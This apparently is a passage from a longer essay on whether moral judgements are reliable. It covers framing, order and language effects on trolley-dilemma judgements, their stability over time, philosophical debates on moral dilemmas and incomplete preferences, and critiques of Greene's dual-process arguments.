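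In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. The safe programme would save 200 people for certain. The gamble had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two per cent chose the safe programme. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, and was told that 400 people would die under the safe programme. Only 22 per cent chose it.

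McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled 146 experiments of this kind with 49,564 participants. When each person saw only one wording, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. This means that two people picked at random, one from each wording group, would differ in the expected direction about 64 times in 100.

The true effect is probably smaller. Small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing from the journals, and suspiciously many published results only just reached statistical significance. When McDonald and colleagues corrected for the missing studies, their estimate fell to 0.22, or about 56 times in 100.

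Most of these results come from the disease problem or close variations on it, but wording can also affect judgements of trolley cases. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a review posted on an online forum, describes an experiment on the switch case. One group read that throwing the switch would result in one death and doing nothing would result in five. The other read that throwing the switch would save five people and doing nothing would save one. The two groups judged the case differently, although each choice had the same outcome in both versions.

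### How many people change their answers

Tversky and Kahneman's two groups differed by 50 percentage points, which implies that at least half of people would change their answer with the wording. The share would be 94 per cent if nobody would choose the safe programme under both wordings, because 72 per cent would then choose it only when they read about lives saved and 22 per cent only when they read about deaths.

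Group totals hide changes in opposite directions, as in the surveys of philosophers. McDonald and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier review by Joanna Demaree-Cotton, who inferred from differences between groups that about 80 per cent of moral intuitions do not change with framing.

To count changes in judgement, researchers have to give both versions to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did this for four types of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects* (2021). They concluded that their results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgements, which is a narrower claim than that moral judgements are generally unreliable. However, people who recognise the second version may repeat their first answer to seem consistent.

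### Dilemmas in a foreign language

Judgements can also shift with the language in which a dilemma is presented. Albert Costa and colleagues (2014) gave people the footbridge case either in their native language or in one they had learned later. In their first experiment, 20 per cent of those who read it in their native language said they would push the man, compared with 33 per cent in a foreign language. Language made little difference in the switch case.

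Later experiments have mostly found an effect in the same direction, but it is modest on average and varies between studies. It is less clear that a foreign language makes people more utilitarian. Michał Białek and colleagues (2019) used the CNI model and found that people reading in a foreign language were less sensitive to both moral norms and consequences. They may have been less engaged by the story or understood less of it.

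### Which case comes first

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which paired cases were presented affected the judgements of professional philosophers and two comparison groups about equally. They were testing what Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls the expertise defence, the argument that shifting judgements only show that untrained people judge badly.

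The order of the cases also seemed to affect the philosophers' principles. Afterwards, 62 per cent of those who had seen the switch case before the push endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46 per cent of those who had seen the push first. This is worrying for anyone who thinks philosophers test their intuitions against their principles, because here the principles changed with the order of the cases.

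Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, then tested whether philosophers would do better under conditions meant to help them. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged the switch case and one other, in which the agent either pushes a man into the trolley's path or drops him there by pulling a lever. They rated each case from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

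| Case | Average rating when it came first | Average rating when it came second |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing the man | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Dropping the man | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |

The rating of the switch case fell by a full point, from fairly good to slightly bad. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* concludes from earlier studies that people will make a later judgement stricter but not more lenient. These figures only partly fit that conclusion, because people also judged pushing and dropping a little more leniently when those cases came second.

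Some of the order effect may come from people trying to be consistent. The share of participants who gave the switch and push cases the same rating was 24 per cent when the switch came first and 45 per cent when the push came first. Someone who has just condemned the push may notice that throwing the switch also kills one person to save five, and condemn that too. Her two answers are then more consistent, but her judgement of the switch case depends on which case she read first.

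Philosophers who knew the trolley problem, claimed expertise in it, or said they already had a stable opinion about it were no less affected by the order than other philosophers. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two cases the same when the switch case came first and 56 per cent when it came second. This shift was larger than among the other philosophers, but with only 99 specialists the difference could be due to chance.

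Order affected participants just as much when they were given time to reflect. Half of them had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question, and the instructions encouraged them to think of arguments on both sides and of other ways to describe the case. This group took about twice as long to answer as the others.

The effect on principles was harder to reproduce. This time 59 per cent of philosophers endorsed double effect after seeing the switch case first and 62 per cent after seeing it second, not a detectable difference. Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that only 66 of their philosophers took the test under conditions close to the original ones, too few for a fair comparison. The 2012 finding is therefore uncertain.

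They did find a related effect in people without philosophy degrees. Of these, 60 per cent endorsed double effect after judging the push, but only 50 per cent did after judging the drop. Both acts use a man's death as a means, so the doctrine applies equally to both. Perhaps people who had judged the push much more harshly than the switch were looking for a principle to explain the difference and chose double effect because it was available, as Haidt would expect.

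The philosophers were also as sensitive to wording as everyone else. In problems like Tversky and Kahneman's, 79 per cent of them chose the gamble when the options described deaths and 32 per cent when they described lives saved. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that this may be rational, because if people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, the safe option is better under that wording. But if that explained the results, wording should have mattered as much in the second problem people read as in the first, and it mattered less. Experts on framing effects presumably know that the numbers are meant to be exact, so they should also have been less affected than others, but they were not.

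Judging a case again may reduce inconsistency more than thinking about it longer the first time. In *Fallible but improvable* (2026), people judged pairs of morally equivalent cases again, either separately, side by side, or side by side after a prompt to check their own consistency. According to the paper's subtitle, repeated evaluation reduced the inconsistency.

### Ways of asking

Justin Landy and colleagues varied how people gave their answers. Across the six studies in *Moral preference reversals*, 719 people compared killing one person directly to save many with killing one person indirectly to save a few. For example, one man might push someone off a bridge to save fifty people, while another drops someone through a trapdoor to save five.

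People thought the direct killing was worse when they rated such acts separately, but thought the indirect killing was worse when they rated the two together. A likely reason is that the horror of the push is obvious straight away, whereas fifty lives are hard to weigh without a comparison. Once the two acts are side by side, the difference of forty-five lives is obvious too.

A person who sees both acts has more information, so this reversal might be a case of learning. That explanation does not work for the other two reversals, which involved a matching task. For example, someone might read that the trapdoor saves five people and say how many the push would have to save to be equally acceptable. If she says twenty, her answer implies that a push that saves fifty is better than the trapdoor. People favoured the direct killing more often when matching than when choosing between the acts or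 rating them.

Landy and colleagues found the matching reversals again when the same people did more than one task. This is stronger evidence of inconsistency than a difference between groups, because the same person's answers implied opposite rankings of the same two acts. People who said they trusted their intuitions were more prone to these reversals.

Adding an option can also shift judgements. In consumer research, people are often more likely to choose an option when a clearly worse version of it is also available, which researchers call the attraction effect. *Ethical choice reversals* (2024) examines this effect in ethical choices and attributes some of the variation in its size to differences in how people rank the options' features.

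### The same question a week later

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, tested whether judgements change over time even when the question stays the same, unlike in the experiments above. They asked 288 people, mostly in Britain, to judge six sacrificial dilemmas and then to judge them again six to eight days later. They changed only the characters' names, so that people would be less likely to remember their first answers. The ratings ran from 1 (definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not), with 4 meaning neither.

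The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66, the same figure Erik Helzer and colleagues found in 2017. Forty-nine per cent of the ratings changed, by an average of nearly two points. Most of these changes only showed people becoming surer or less sure of the same verdict, or moving to or from the midpoint, but 14 per cent of the ratings crossed from one side to the other. The share that crossed was lowest for a surgeon who kills a patient for his organs (8 per cent) and highest for a woman who diverts poisonous gas towards one worker to save five (20 per cent). For the footbridge case it was 10 per cent.

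In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) found that judgements about dilemmas were roughly as stable as answers to two questionnaires about general moral views, one of which was the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Dilemmas are designed to be hard, so one might expect judgements about them to be unusually unstable, as Rehren did.

People can reasonably change their minds over a week if they have thought of a good reason, and a change made for a good reason should usually last. To see whether people had such reasons, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked them to judge the dilemmas a third time, again about a week later, and 241 did so. The changes generally did not persist, and people who had changed their judgements between the first two rounds were more likely than others to change them again.

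Only 16 per cent of people said they had changed their mind about any of the dilemmas after thinking about or discussing them, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the changes in judgement. People who scored higher on tests of open-minded or reflective thinking were not consistently more likely to change their judgements. This evidence suggests that reasons explain only a minority of the changes, but it is not decisive, because people are often wrong about why they changed their minds.

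### From judgement to action

People's answers may also differ from what they would do. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants could press a button to shock one mouse instead of five. More people pressed it than said they would when they only read about the choice. The shocks were fake, and ScienceAlert reports that some participants later said they had realised this.

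This gap is not quite an inconsistency in moral judgement. People who answer "Would you press the button?" are predicting their own behaviour, and they can be wrong about it without having two moral views.

The people who faced the mice had also answered ordinary hypothetical dilemmas, but their answers did not predict whether they pressed the button. The British Psychological Society's *Psychology’s favourite moral thought experiment doesn’t predict real-world behaviour* adds that, among those who pressed it, people with more utilitarian answers pressed faster and felt less doubt. The failure to predict who pressed is less surprising given that five in six people did, which left little variation to predict. Someone may also refuse to kill a man but still be willing to give a mouse a non-lethal shock.

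Bostyn, in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, describes a later version with human volunteers. Two people are about to receive a painful but medically safe shock, and the participant can redirect it to a third person. This time, participants' answers to standard hypothetical dilemmas predicted their choices to some extent, so those answers seem related to behaviour, at least when the victims are human.

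### Noise, near-ties and missing values

Despite these shifts, people's judgements are too stable to be mere reactions to each question, with no underlying moral values behind them. The correlation between answers in one week and the next was 0.66. In the footbridge case, it was 0.72 between the first two rounds and 0.85 between the last two. Scores based on many dilemmas, such as the CNI model's measures of sensitivity to consequences and norms, can be even more stable.

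Ordinary carelessness could account for much of the change over time. Suppose that everyone has a fixed view of each dilemma but gives the opposite answer by mistake 7.6 per cent of the time. Two answers will differ when exactly one of them is a mistake, which happens with probability

$$2 \times 0.076 \times 0.924 \approx 0.14$$

This is the share of ratings that crossed the midpoint. A person who slips about once in every 13 answers would look as changeable as the people in the study. But random slips cannot explain the effects of wording and order, because they would be equally common in every group and would not push one group's answers in a particular direction.

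Near-indifference explains more of those effects. In the disease problem, both programmes save 200 people on average, so someone who cares only about the expected number of survivors has no reason to prefer either, and a small change in wording can determine their choice. Likewise, the order of the trolley cases had the most effect on the switch case, whose average rating was close to the midpoint. The fewest ratings crossed over in the case of a surgeon who kills a patient for his organs, which few people are close to undecided about.

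A person who is nearly undecided should move from, say, 3 to 5, but the ratings that crossed the midpoint moved by an average of 3.56 points out of a possible six. In the surgeon dilemma the average was 4.55. Some of these people had probably misread the story or clicked carelessly in one of the two weeks.

Landy and colleagues prefer the explanation that people sometimes construct a moral judgement on the spot, to suit the task. The reversals they found are the best evidence for this, because slips and near-ties would not reverse a whole group's preference between two acts when the method changes. But people could still bring the same concerns to every task, caring about both the number of lives and the directness of the killing, and give more weight to whichever the task makes easier to judge.

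Most judgements do not flip between rounds, which is the obvious reply to the worry about instability. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong collected 1,728 pairs of answers in the first two rounds (288 people times six dilemmas). About 240 pairs (14 per cent) crossed the midpoint, and another 11 per cent moved onto or off it. In the remaining three quarters, the person took the same side both times or stayed neutral both times.

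The reversals were spread across many people, and most people seem to have been steady on most dilemmas and wavered on one or two. If each answer had an independent 14 per cent chance of crossing the midpoint, about 40 per cent of people would have no reversals across the six dilemmas. The actual figure was 46 per cent, so reversals were only slightly more concentrated than expected by chance.

Some psychologists classify people as utilitarian or deontological by their answer to a single dilemma, but Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong calculate that about one person in seven would get a different label a week later. Averaging over many dilemmas reduces this problem because random changes cancel out, but it does not remove a bias from the wording or method, which may push every answer the same way. Three quarters of the participants held their position, but they all read each story in almost the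 same words and in the same order both times. Fewer might have held it if the wording or order had changed.

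## Whether conflicting values are inconsistent values

A person could give the same answer to a dilemma every time, however it is worded, and still hold values that conflict, such as saving five people and killing nobody. If such a conflict makes values inconsistent, then everyone who feels torn by the footbridge case has inconsistent values, and we need no experiment to show it.

### Beliefs and desires

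In *Ethical Consistency* (1965), the British philosopher Bernard Williams compared moral conflicts with conflicts between beliefs and conflicts between desires. Suppose a man at a party believes that the last train leaves at eleven, and also that it leaves at midnight. When he notices that these can't both be true, he has a reason to give one up, and if he learns that the train leaves at eleven, he drops the other belief. But suppose he wants to catch the train and also wants to stay at the party. Finding out that he can't do both doesn't show that either desire was a mistake, and if he leaves to catch the train, he may still wish he had stayed.

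Williams thought that moral conflicts are more like conflicts of desire than conflicts of belief, because the obligation a person doesn't act on can survive the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) illustrates this with a ship's officer who beats drowning people away from an overcrowded lifeboat. He saves as many people as anyone could, but the memory torments him. It would be wrong to tell him that he did what morality required and so shouldn't give it a second thought. Williams called this feeling agent-regret, which is a person's regret that they were the one who did something, as well as regret that it happened.

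Williams considered only conflicts that the facts create. He set aside the case of a man who thinks he ought to avoid all blood sports and also ought to go foxhunting, because nobody could ever do both. Most conflicts do depend on the facts. *Safe by Design Regulation for Academic Experimentation and Value Conflicts* (Ishmaev, Vermaas and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of nanoparticles that make car tyres more fuel-efficient but may harm people's health when they escape into the air. Saving fuel is consistent in principle with protecting health, and the two conflict here only because of how these particles behave.

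### Two promises

Some philosophers think that even a conflict created by the facts leads to a contradiction. Suppose Mary promises to meet one friend off a plane at four and another at the gym at seven. The plane is three hours late, and the airport is far from the gym. Let $A$ be meeting the plane and $B$ be going to the gym, and write $O$ for "Mary ought to" and $\Diamond$ for "Mary can".

1. $OA$: Mary ought to meet the plane.
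2. $OB$: Mary ought to go to the gym.
3. $\neg\Diamond(A \wedge B)$: she cannot do both.
4. $O(A \wedge B)$: she ought to do both. This follows from lines 1 and 2 if two obligations always imply an obligation to do both things, a principle that philosophers call agglomeration.
5. $\neg O(A \wedge B)$: it is not true that she ought to do both. This follows from line 3 if "ought" implies "can".

Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other. In *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, McConnell (1978) concludes that we have to give up at least one of three plausible claims: that genuine dilemmas exist, that "ought" implies "can", and that obligations agglomerate.

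In 1980 the American philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus replied that a moral code can produce dilemmas without being inconsistent. She proposed that a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. Mary's promises are consistent by this definition, because she could have kept both if the plane had been on time, and we can imagine a world in which no two promises ever clash. The foxhunter's principles are inconsistent, because he could not follow both in any possible world.

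By Marcus's test, "save lives" and "do not kill" are consistent rules, since people could obey both in a world where saving lives never required killing. This is a low standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* gives the example of a defence lawyer who must keep her client's secrets and must also tell the court if he lies under oath. Her duties pass the test because they would never conflict if clients never lied, but that doesn't help her when her client does lie.

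Marcus's definition also applies to rules, not to verdicts on particular acts. It shows that someone can value both saving lives and not killing without contradiction, but it can't show that she is right to pull the lever and refuse to push. It also doesn't block the argument about Mary, whose plane really is late. Anyone who thinks Mary faces a genuine dilemma must still reject one of the principles used in lines 4 and 5.

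### Which principle to give up

Williams rejected agglomeration. He pointed out that a person in Mary's position thinks she ought to do each thing, but not that she ought to do both, just as she can do each but not both.

That seems right about Mary, but dropping agglomeration would also block reasonable inferences. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, borrows an example from the philosopher John Horty. Smith's country requires him either to fight in the army or to do some other form of service. Smith is a pacifist, so he ought not to fight. He clearly ought to do the other service, but to derive this we have to combine his two obligations. Beirlaen suggests that obligations should agglomerate only when a person can fulfil both. This lets us derive Smith's obligation to do the other service while avoiding the contradiction in Mary's case.

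Defenders of dilemmas face another argument that their view leads to a contradiction. If Mary goes to the gym, she cannot be at the airport. Suppose that when we ought to do something, we also ought to do whatever it necessarily involves. Then, because Mary ought to go to the gym, she ought not to be at the airport, although she also ought to be there. Most systems of deontic logic, the logic of obligation, do not allow the same act to be both required and forbidden.

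The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this argument stronger than the one from agglomeration, because its principles are harder to deny. Defenders of dilemmas usually deny that an obligation to act extends to everything the act involves, and they have some independent reason to do so. For example, a passer-by ought to help a man whom robbers have beaten. He can do this only if robbers have beaten the man, but it doesn't follow that the robbers ought to have beaten him.

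### Does regret prove that both obligations were real?

McConnell prefers to deny that genuine dilemmas exist. He thinks there can be a right answer even when nobody knows what it is, just as historians can lack the evidence to decide between two hypotheses although only one of them is true. He also rejects the argument from regret, because we can reasonably regret the loss of something good even if we did nothing wrong. An army medic who amputates a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will regret the pain she causes, but she has no reason to think she acted wrongly.

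Defenders of dilemmas may reply that people in these situations feel remorse, which involves believing that one has done wrong. But calling this remorse appropriate assumes what they set out to prove. Similarly, Fives (2024) thinks Williams still has to explain why anyone should feel regret over a defeated reason. So the officer's torment is weak evidence that he broke an obligation. People can feel guilty about accidents they could not have prevented, as a careful driver may after killing a child who sledges under his car.

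McConnell allows that a person who makes two promises he knows to conflict will do wrong whatever he does. Johnson, in a master's thesis at McMaster University, asks why fault should matter. If Mary had known all along that the plane would land at seven, she would face the same choice on Friday evening. If logic rules out her dilemma when the airline is to blame, it should also rule it out when she is.

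### Ross's prima facie duties

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the British philosopher W. D. Ross described a way to accept conflicts without contradiction. He held that we have several basic "prima facie" duties, such as keeping promises, repairing harm we have done, helping others and not injuring them. Each counts in favour of an act, but another may outweigh it. A person's actual duty depends on all the prima facie duties that apply. Mary has a prima facie duty to each friend, but only one actual duty, perhaps to the friend who would otherwise be stranded at the airport.

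Ross did not think that the duties had a fixed order. Preventing serious harm matters more than keeping a trivial promise, but keeping an important promise can matter more than preventing a slight harm. He also thought that a person who rightly breaks a promise should make it up to the person they promised, so the outweighed duty still has some effect.

This is close to what Williams wanted, but he thought it misrepresented conflict to say that only one of the obligations was ever fully real. Queloz (2024) writes in *Moralism as a Dualism in Ethics and Politics* that Williams objected to a picture of morality on which doing the right thing can hurt people's interests but can never have a moral cost. Ross can answer that the friend Mary lets down is owed something. He and Williams still disagree about whether Mary wrongs that friend, but neither thinks she contradicts herself by caring about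 both promises.

Ross's view also fits someone who would pull the lever but not push the man, if she thinks the duty not to injure is stronger when she uses his body to stop the trolley. But Ross gave no formula for weighing duties, so his theory could fit almost any pair of verdicts. It explains how the two answers could be consistent but provides no way to check whether they are.

### Gaps and circles

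Weighing conflicting values may not always produce an answer. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who had to choose between staying with his mother, who depended on him, and leaving to fight the Germans. Perhaps he cannot say that either choice is better. But the choices don't seem exactly equal, because then any small advantage would settle the matter, and he would probably still be torn if he learned that the journey to join the Free French would be slightly more comfortable than he had thought.

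A ranking is incomplete if it neither places one of two options above the other nor ranks them as equally good. As *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* explains, the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that dilemmas can arise because we cannot always compare different sources of value.

An incomplete ranking leaves some options unranked against each other, whereas an intransitive ranking puts options in a circle. Suppose Ana is choosing where to volunteer. She prefers the hospice to the school, the school to the shelter, and the shelter to the hospice, each by enough to pay £10 for the change. She starts at the shelter and pays £10 to move to the school, another £10 to move to the hospice, and another £10 to move back to the shelter. She preferred each move to staying put, but this series of trades, which philosophers call a money pump, has left her where she began and £30 poorer.

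Ben's preferences are incomplete rather than circular. He prefers the hospice job with free lunches to the same job without them, but he does not rank the school job against either version. If his preferences are transitive and he changes jobs only when he prefers the new one, nobody can exploit him. Each change takes him to a job he prefers to all his previous ones, so he can never return to an earlier job or end up in a worse one.

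However, Ben might also agree to moves that he neither prefers nor objects to. He could give up the hospice with lunches for the school, then give up the school for the hospice without lunches. He would then be worse off by his own standards, although he thought neither move was for the worse. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson argues from cases like this that incomplete preferences are irrational. He assumes that a rational choice depends only on what a person can still get, not on what they have already given up.

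Defenders of incomplete preferences reject that assumption. Ben can remember that he gave up the free lunches and refuse any later swap that would leave him with a worse version of the same job. This policy seems sensible, and it protects him without forcing him to decide whether the school is better than the hospice. Ana's circular preferences are a more serious fault, because she can avoid the trap only by refusing a move she prefers.

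An experiment that makes people choose can easily make a gap in their preferences look like a circle. Ben's two swaps would violate GARP, the consistency test that Guzmán and colleagues used, although his preferences contain no circle. The usual pair of trolley answers isn't a circle either, because approving of one act and condemning another doesn't rank three options in a loop. The reversals that Landy and colleagues found are closer to a circle, because people's answers put the same two killings in opposite orders when the task changed.

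### Putting a price on a life

People often refuse to compare certain values. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls a value sacred if a community treats it as too important to trade for money or convenience. He describes trading a sacred value for an ordinary one, such as a life for money, as a taboo trade-off. A tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other, such as one person's life against another's.

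Tetlock and colleagues (2000) asked people to judge a hospital administrator who could save a five-year-old boy, Johnny, by paying for a liver transplant. In the taboo version, the operation would cost $1 million that the hospital could spend on other things, such as equipment and doctors' salaries. In the tragic version, saving Johnny would mean not saving another child. People thought better of the administrator if he agonised over the choice between two children. When he agonised over the money, they thought worse of him, even if he decided to save Johnny.

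Yet Tetlock's research suggests that people object less to a taboo trade-off when decision-makers present it as a tragic choice between lives. The administrator could do this by explaining that the $1 million will save other patients. The sum would not change, and better equipment and doctors would presumably have saved lives in the original story too.

An incomplete ranking doesn't explain the outrage well. Someone with no verdict between Johnny and the money should be unsure what the administrator ought to do, and might accept either choice. But the participants seemed to have a clear verdict in favour of saving Johnny. Incompleteness better fits the tragic version, where they respected the administrator for finding the choice hard.

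People may rank a life above any amount of money, but hardly anyone lives by that ranking. It would settle the choice between Johnny and the money, and it would explain why hesitation offends people, since the decision should have been easy. Yet people buy cheaper cars with fewer safety features, accepting a slightly higher risk of death to save money. Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner (2000) found that people who said they would never trade away a value often changed their minds after thinking of counterexamples. They were also more willing to make trade-offs when the harm to that value was small or unlikely.

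The philosopher Lisa Tessman has a less rigid idea of an absolute value. She thinks some moral requirements are non-negotiable, meaning no benefit can make up for violating them. Two such requirements can still conflict, and then a person fails morally whatever she does. This view fits people's respect for an administrator who agonises over the choice between two children. It doesn't explain why describing the money differently should make the taboo trade-off more acceptable, unless people had overlooked the other patients.

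The refusal may also be partly a public stance. An administrator who has to consider whether a child is worth $1 million seems like someone who might betray other people for money too, and by condemning him we show that we would not. This would explain why people blamed him for hesitating even when he made the right choice. It would also explain why the description matters, because an administrator who talks about other patients shows that he cares about lives.

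Public outrage at comparing lives with money can be sincere. Tetlock and colleagues found that people who had considered taboo trade-offs were more willing to volunteer for a campaign to promote organ donation, as if to restore their own sense of being moral. The outrage therefore probably comes from a sincerely held rule against making such comparisons openly, which people apply less strictly when nobody mentions the comparison.

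Someone who follows this rule may be inconsistent about outcomes, because she can condemn a decision under one description and accept it under another even though the same patients live and die. She is consistent if she also cares about the motives that the description reveals. The war dilemma doesn't show which is true, because its participants traded soldiers' lives for civilians' lives, a tragic trade-off, and no one asked them how many lives they would give up to save money.

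## Does the psychology show which intuitions to distrust?

A person whose moral judgements contradict each other has to give up at least one of them. Greene and the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer think psychology can help her choose which. They argue that research on trolley cases gives us reason to distrust deontological intuitions, such as the feeling that we must not push the man off the footbridge, but not utilitarian ones.

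Greene has two arguments for distrusting deontological intuitions. One, which Singer also made in a 2005 article, is that they respond to things that don't matter morally. The other is that automatic responses are unreliable when a problem is new to us, so we should reason about consequences instead.

### The argument from irrelevant factors

Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, sets out the argument that Greene and Singer share:

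1. The emotional processing behind deontological intuitions responds to whether a harm is personal or impersonal.
2. Whether a harm is personal or impersonal is morally irrelevant.
3. So this processing responds to something morally irrelevant.
4. So deontological intuitions, unlike utilitarian ones, should carry no weight.

Like Greene, Singer thinks we evolved strong emotional reactions to close-range violence, which was the only kind possible for most of human history. He sees no reason why killing someone by an ancient method should be morally worse than doing so by a modern one.

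Berker points out that evolution presumably shaped our utilitarian intuitions too, and our ability to do mathematics, so an evolutionary origin doesn't by itself discredit deontological intuitions. Showing that they are emotional isn't enough either, since many philosophers think emotions help us notice what matters. To dismiss them as unreliable mental shortcuts, we would need to already know the right answers, as we do in puzzles about probability but not in ethics.

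De Neys (2020), in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, warns against the related mistake of concluding that utilitarian answers are correct because they come from deliberate thinking. Psychologists often call deliberate thinking "System 2" and associate it with correct answers to logic puzzles, which may lead people to this conclusion. De Neys disputes deliberation's link to correctness and its link to utilitarian answers.

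### Testing the steps

Whether the first premise is true depends on what "personal" means. Greene's original definition excluded harms that come from deflecting an existing threat. Berker adapts a counterexample from the philosopher Frances Kamm. Five people are on a wheeled platform in the trolley's path. You can push the platform clear, but it will then roll down a hill and crush a bystander. This harm is personal by Greene's definition because the push creates a new threat, yet Berker expects most people to approve of pushing the platform.

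Greene has since given up that definition, and his later experiments suggest that people respond to personal force combined with an intention to harm. But Berker notes that in the same experiments, people who weren't sure that killing the man would save the five were more likely to condemn it. The chance of success matters on almost any moral view, so some of the resistance to pushing was a response to a morally relevant factor.

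The second premise is a moral claim, as Greene and Singer both accept, but a modest one if "personal" just means using one's own muscular force. The philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell count this as a strength of the argument, because even a deontologist can agree that muscular force makes no moral difference. The old definition of "personal" made the premise far more controversial. Thomson, for example, thought in 1985 that it could matter whether someone redirects an existing threat or creates a new one.

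Even if both premises are true, it doesn't follow that pushing the man is permissible. If personal force is irrelevant, people should judge pushing him the same way as dropping him through a trapdoor, but they could do this by condemning both, as someone who accepts the doctrine of double effect would.

Greene (2014), in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, recognises the problem and asks whether people are too sensitive to personal force in the footbridge case or not sensitive enough in the switch case. Dale and Gawronski (2022), in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, conclude that the argument shows only that people's judgements of trolley cases go wrong somewhere. They add that it doesn't extend to deontological judgements in general. Someone who thinks she should keep a promise or shouldn't shoplift is probably not reacting to personal force.

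A deontologist can also use this kind of argument against utilitarianism. Königs (2018), in *On the normative insignificance of neuroscience and dual-process theory*, imagines a switch case in which the one person on the side track is your own child. Many people would say that a utilitarian verdict ignores something important here. Utilitarians can answer that kinship is irrelevant, but this is just what their opponents deny.

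### Do the brain scans matter?

Berker's main objection is that the appeal to neuroscience contributes nothing to the argument and "provides no new traction on this old debate". The argument would be just as good without the word "emotional" in its first premise, or if a single mental process produced both kinds of answer. We need to know only which features of a case affect people's judgements and whether those features matter, and a brain scan cannot show whether they matter.

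He allows neuroscience a smaller role. If a brain area that distinguishes intentional from accidental acts becomes active when people consider certain dilemmas, researchers might check whether intention explains people's answers. But once they know it does, the scan has no further part in the moral argument.

Berker is right about the scans, but experiments on behaviour could still help show which intuitions to distrust. Suppose a study found that judges give longer sentences just before lunch. To criticise them, we would need the moral premise that a judge's hunger should not affect a sentence. Nobody disputes that premise, and we would not have known about the problem without the study. The experiments on personal force could be useful in the same way.

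Greene replied to Berker in unpublished notes in 2010, arguing that dual-process theory shows why nobody is likely to discredit utilitarian judgements in the same way. People who make utilitarian judgements consciously apply a principle, whereas people who make deontological ones are often unaware of what they are responding to. Königs answers that someone can consciously apply a principle that leaves out something important. The parent who treats her own child as one life among six may know exactly which principle she is following, but this doesn't show that the principle is right.

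### The argument from unfamiliar problems

In 2014 Greene put more weight on his other argument, which does depend on dual-process theory. In a slightly shortened version of Dale and Gawronski's reconstruction, it runs:

1. When we face an unfamiliar moral problem, we should trust controlled reasoning more than automatic responses.
2. Many important moral problems are unfamiliar.
3. Automatic emotional processes produce deontological judgements, and controlled reasoning produces utilitarian ones.
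4. So when we face an unfamiliar moral problem, we should trust utilitarian judgements more than deontological ones.

Greene calls a problem unfamiliar if we have inadequate evolutionary, cultural or personal experience with it. Automatic responses have to get their information from one of these sources, so he thinks it would be a "cognitive miracle" if they worked well without any of them. His examples include climate change, global poverty and the trolley cases. This argument has a milder conclusion than the argument from irrelevant factors, because people can still trust their deontological intuitions about familiar problems.

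The first premise is plausible for skills that we learn from feedback. A child who touches a hot stove feels pain at once and learns not to do it again. But Königs objects that a wrong moral judgement causes no such pain, and that people can be wrong about capital punishment all their lives without noticing. Cultures don't reliably correct moral mistakes either, since a norm can spread by benefiting the people powerful enough to teach it. People in a society with centuries of experience of slavery may have very confident intuitions about it. So experience may not make automatic responses trustworthy even when a problem is familiar.

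Königs also doubts that controlled reasoning can take the place of intuition. We can use it to work out how to reduce emissions once we have decided what we owe to future generations and poor countries. But what we owe them is a moral question, on which utilitarians and deontologists may disagree.

It is also hard to say which problems are unfamiliar. The footbridge case is bizarre, but people have always been able to push each other off high places. Only the certainty that doing so will save five lives is new. As Bammel explains, Greene counts almost any moral question as unfamiliar if people have no intuitive consensus on what to do. But people have presumably always disagreed about how much they owe their relatives compared with strangers, so disagreement is poor evidence that a problem is new.

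### If dual-process theory is false

Dale and Gawronski mainly criticise the third premise, using the CNI model's separate scores for consequences, norms and inaction. If Greene is right, distracting people should make them less sensitive to consequences. In two studies by Gawronski and colleagues, it only made them more reluctant to act. Asking people what they would do, instead of what is acceptable, involves them more personally, so it should have made them more sensitive to norms. It made them less sensitive to norms and, again, more reluctant to act.

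A defender of Greene could say that reluctance to act is the sign of a deontological response. That would explain both results, but not another experiment, in which a happy mood made people less sensitive to norms and did not change their preference for inaction. If happiness weakens the emotion behind deontological responses, as Greene's allies have suggested, it should have made people more willing to act. Dale and Gawronski think the theory can explain all these results only by linking emotion to norms in one experiment and to inaction in another.

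These results are evidence against simply pairing emotion with deontological answers and reasoning with utilitarian ones, but they are not decisive. As Dale and Gawronski acknowledge, asking people what they would do differs from asking them what is acceptable in more ways than personal involvement. The CNI model also doesn't identify mental processes, so Greene could still be right about what happens in people's brains when they consider the footbridge case.

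Greene's conclusion about climate change and poverty also requires a dual-process theory of moral judgement in general. Kahane distinguishes this grand theory from a modest one, which covers only trolley-style cases. Nearly all the evidence concerns the modest theory.

If dual-process theory is false, the argument from unfamiliar problems fails, at least in this form. The argument from irrelevant factors is unaffected because it does not depend on the theory, but it does not show which trolley judgement to give up. Greene had hoped to settle that with the argument from unfamiliar problems.

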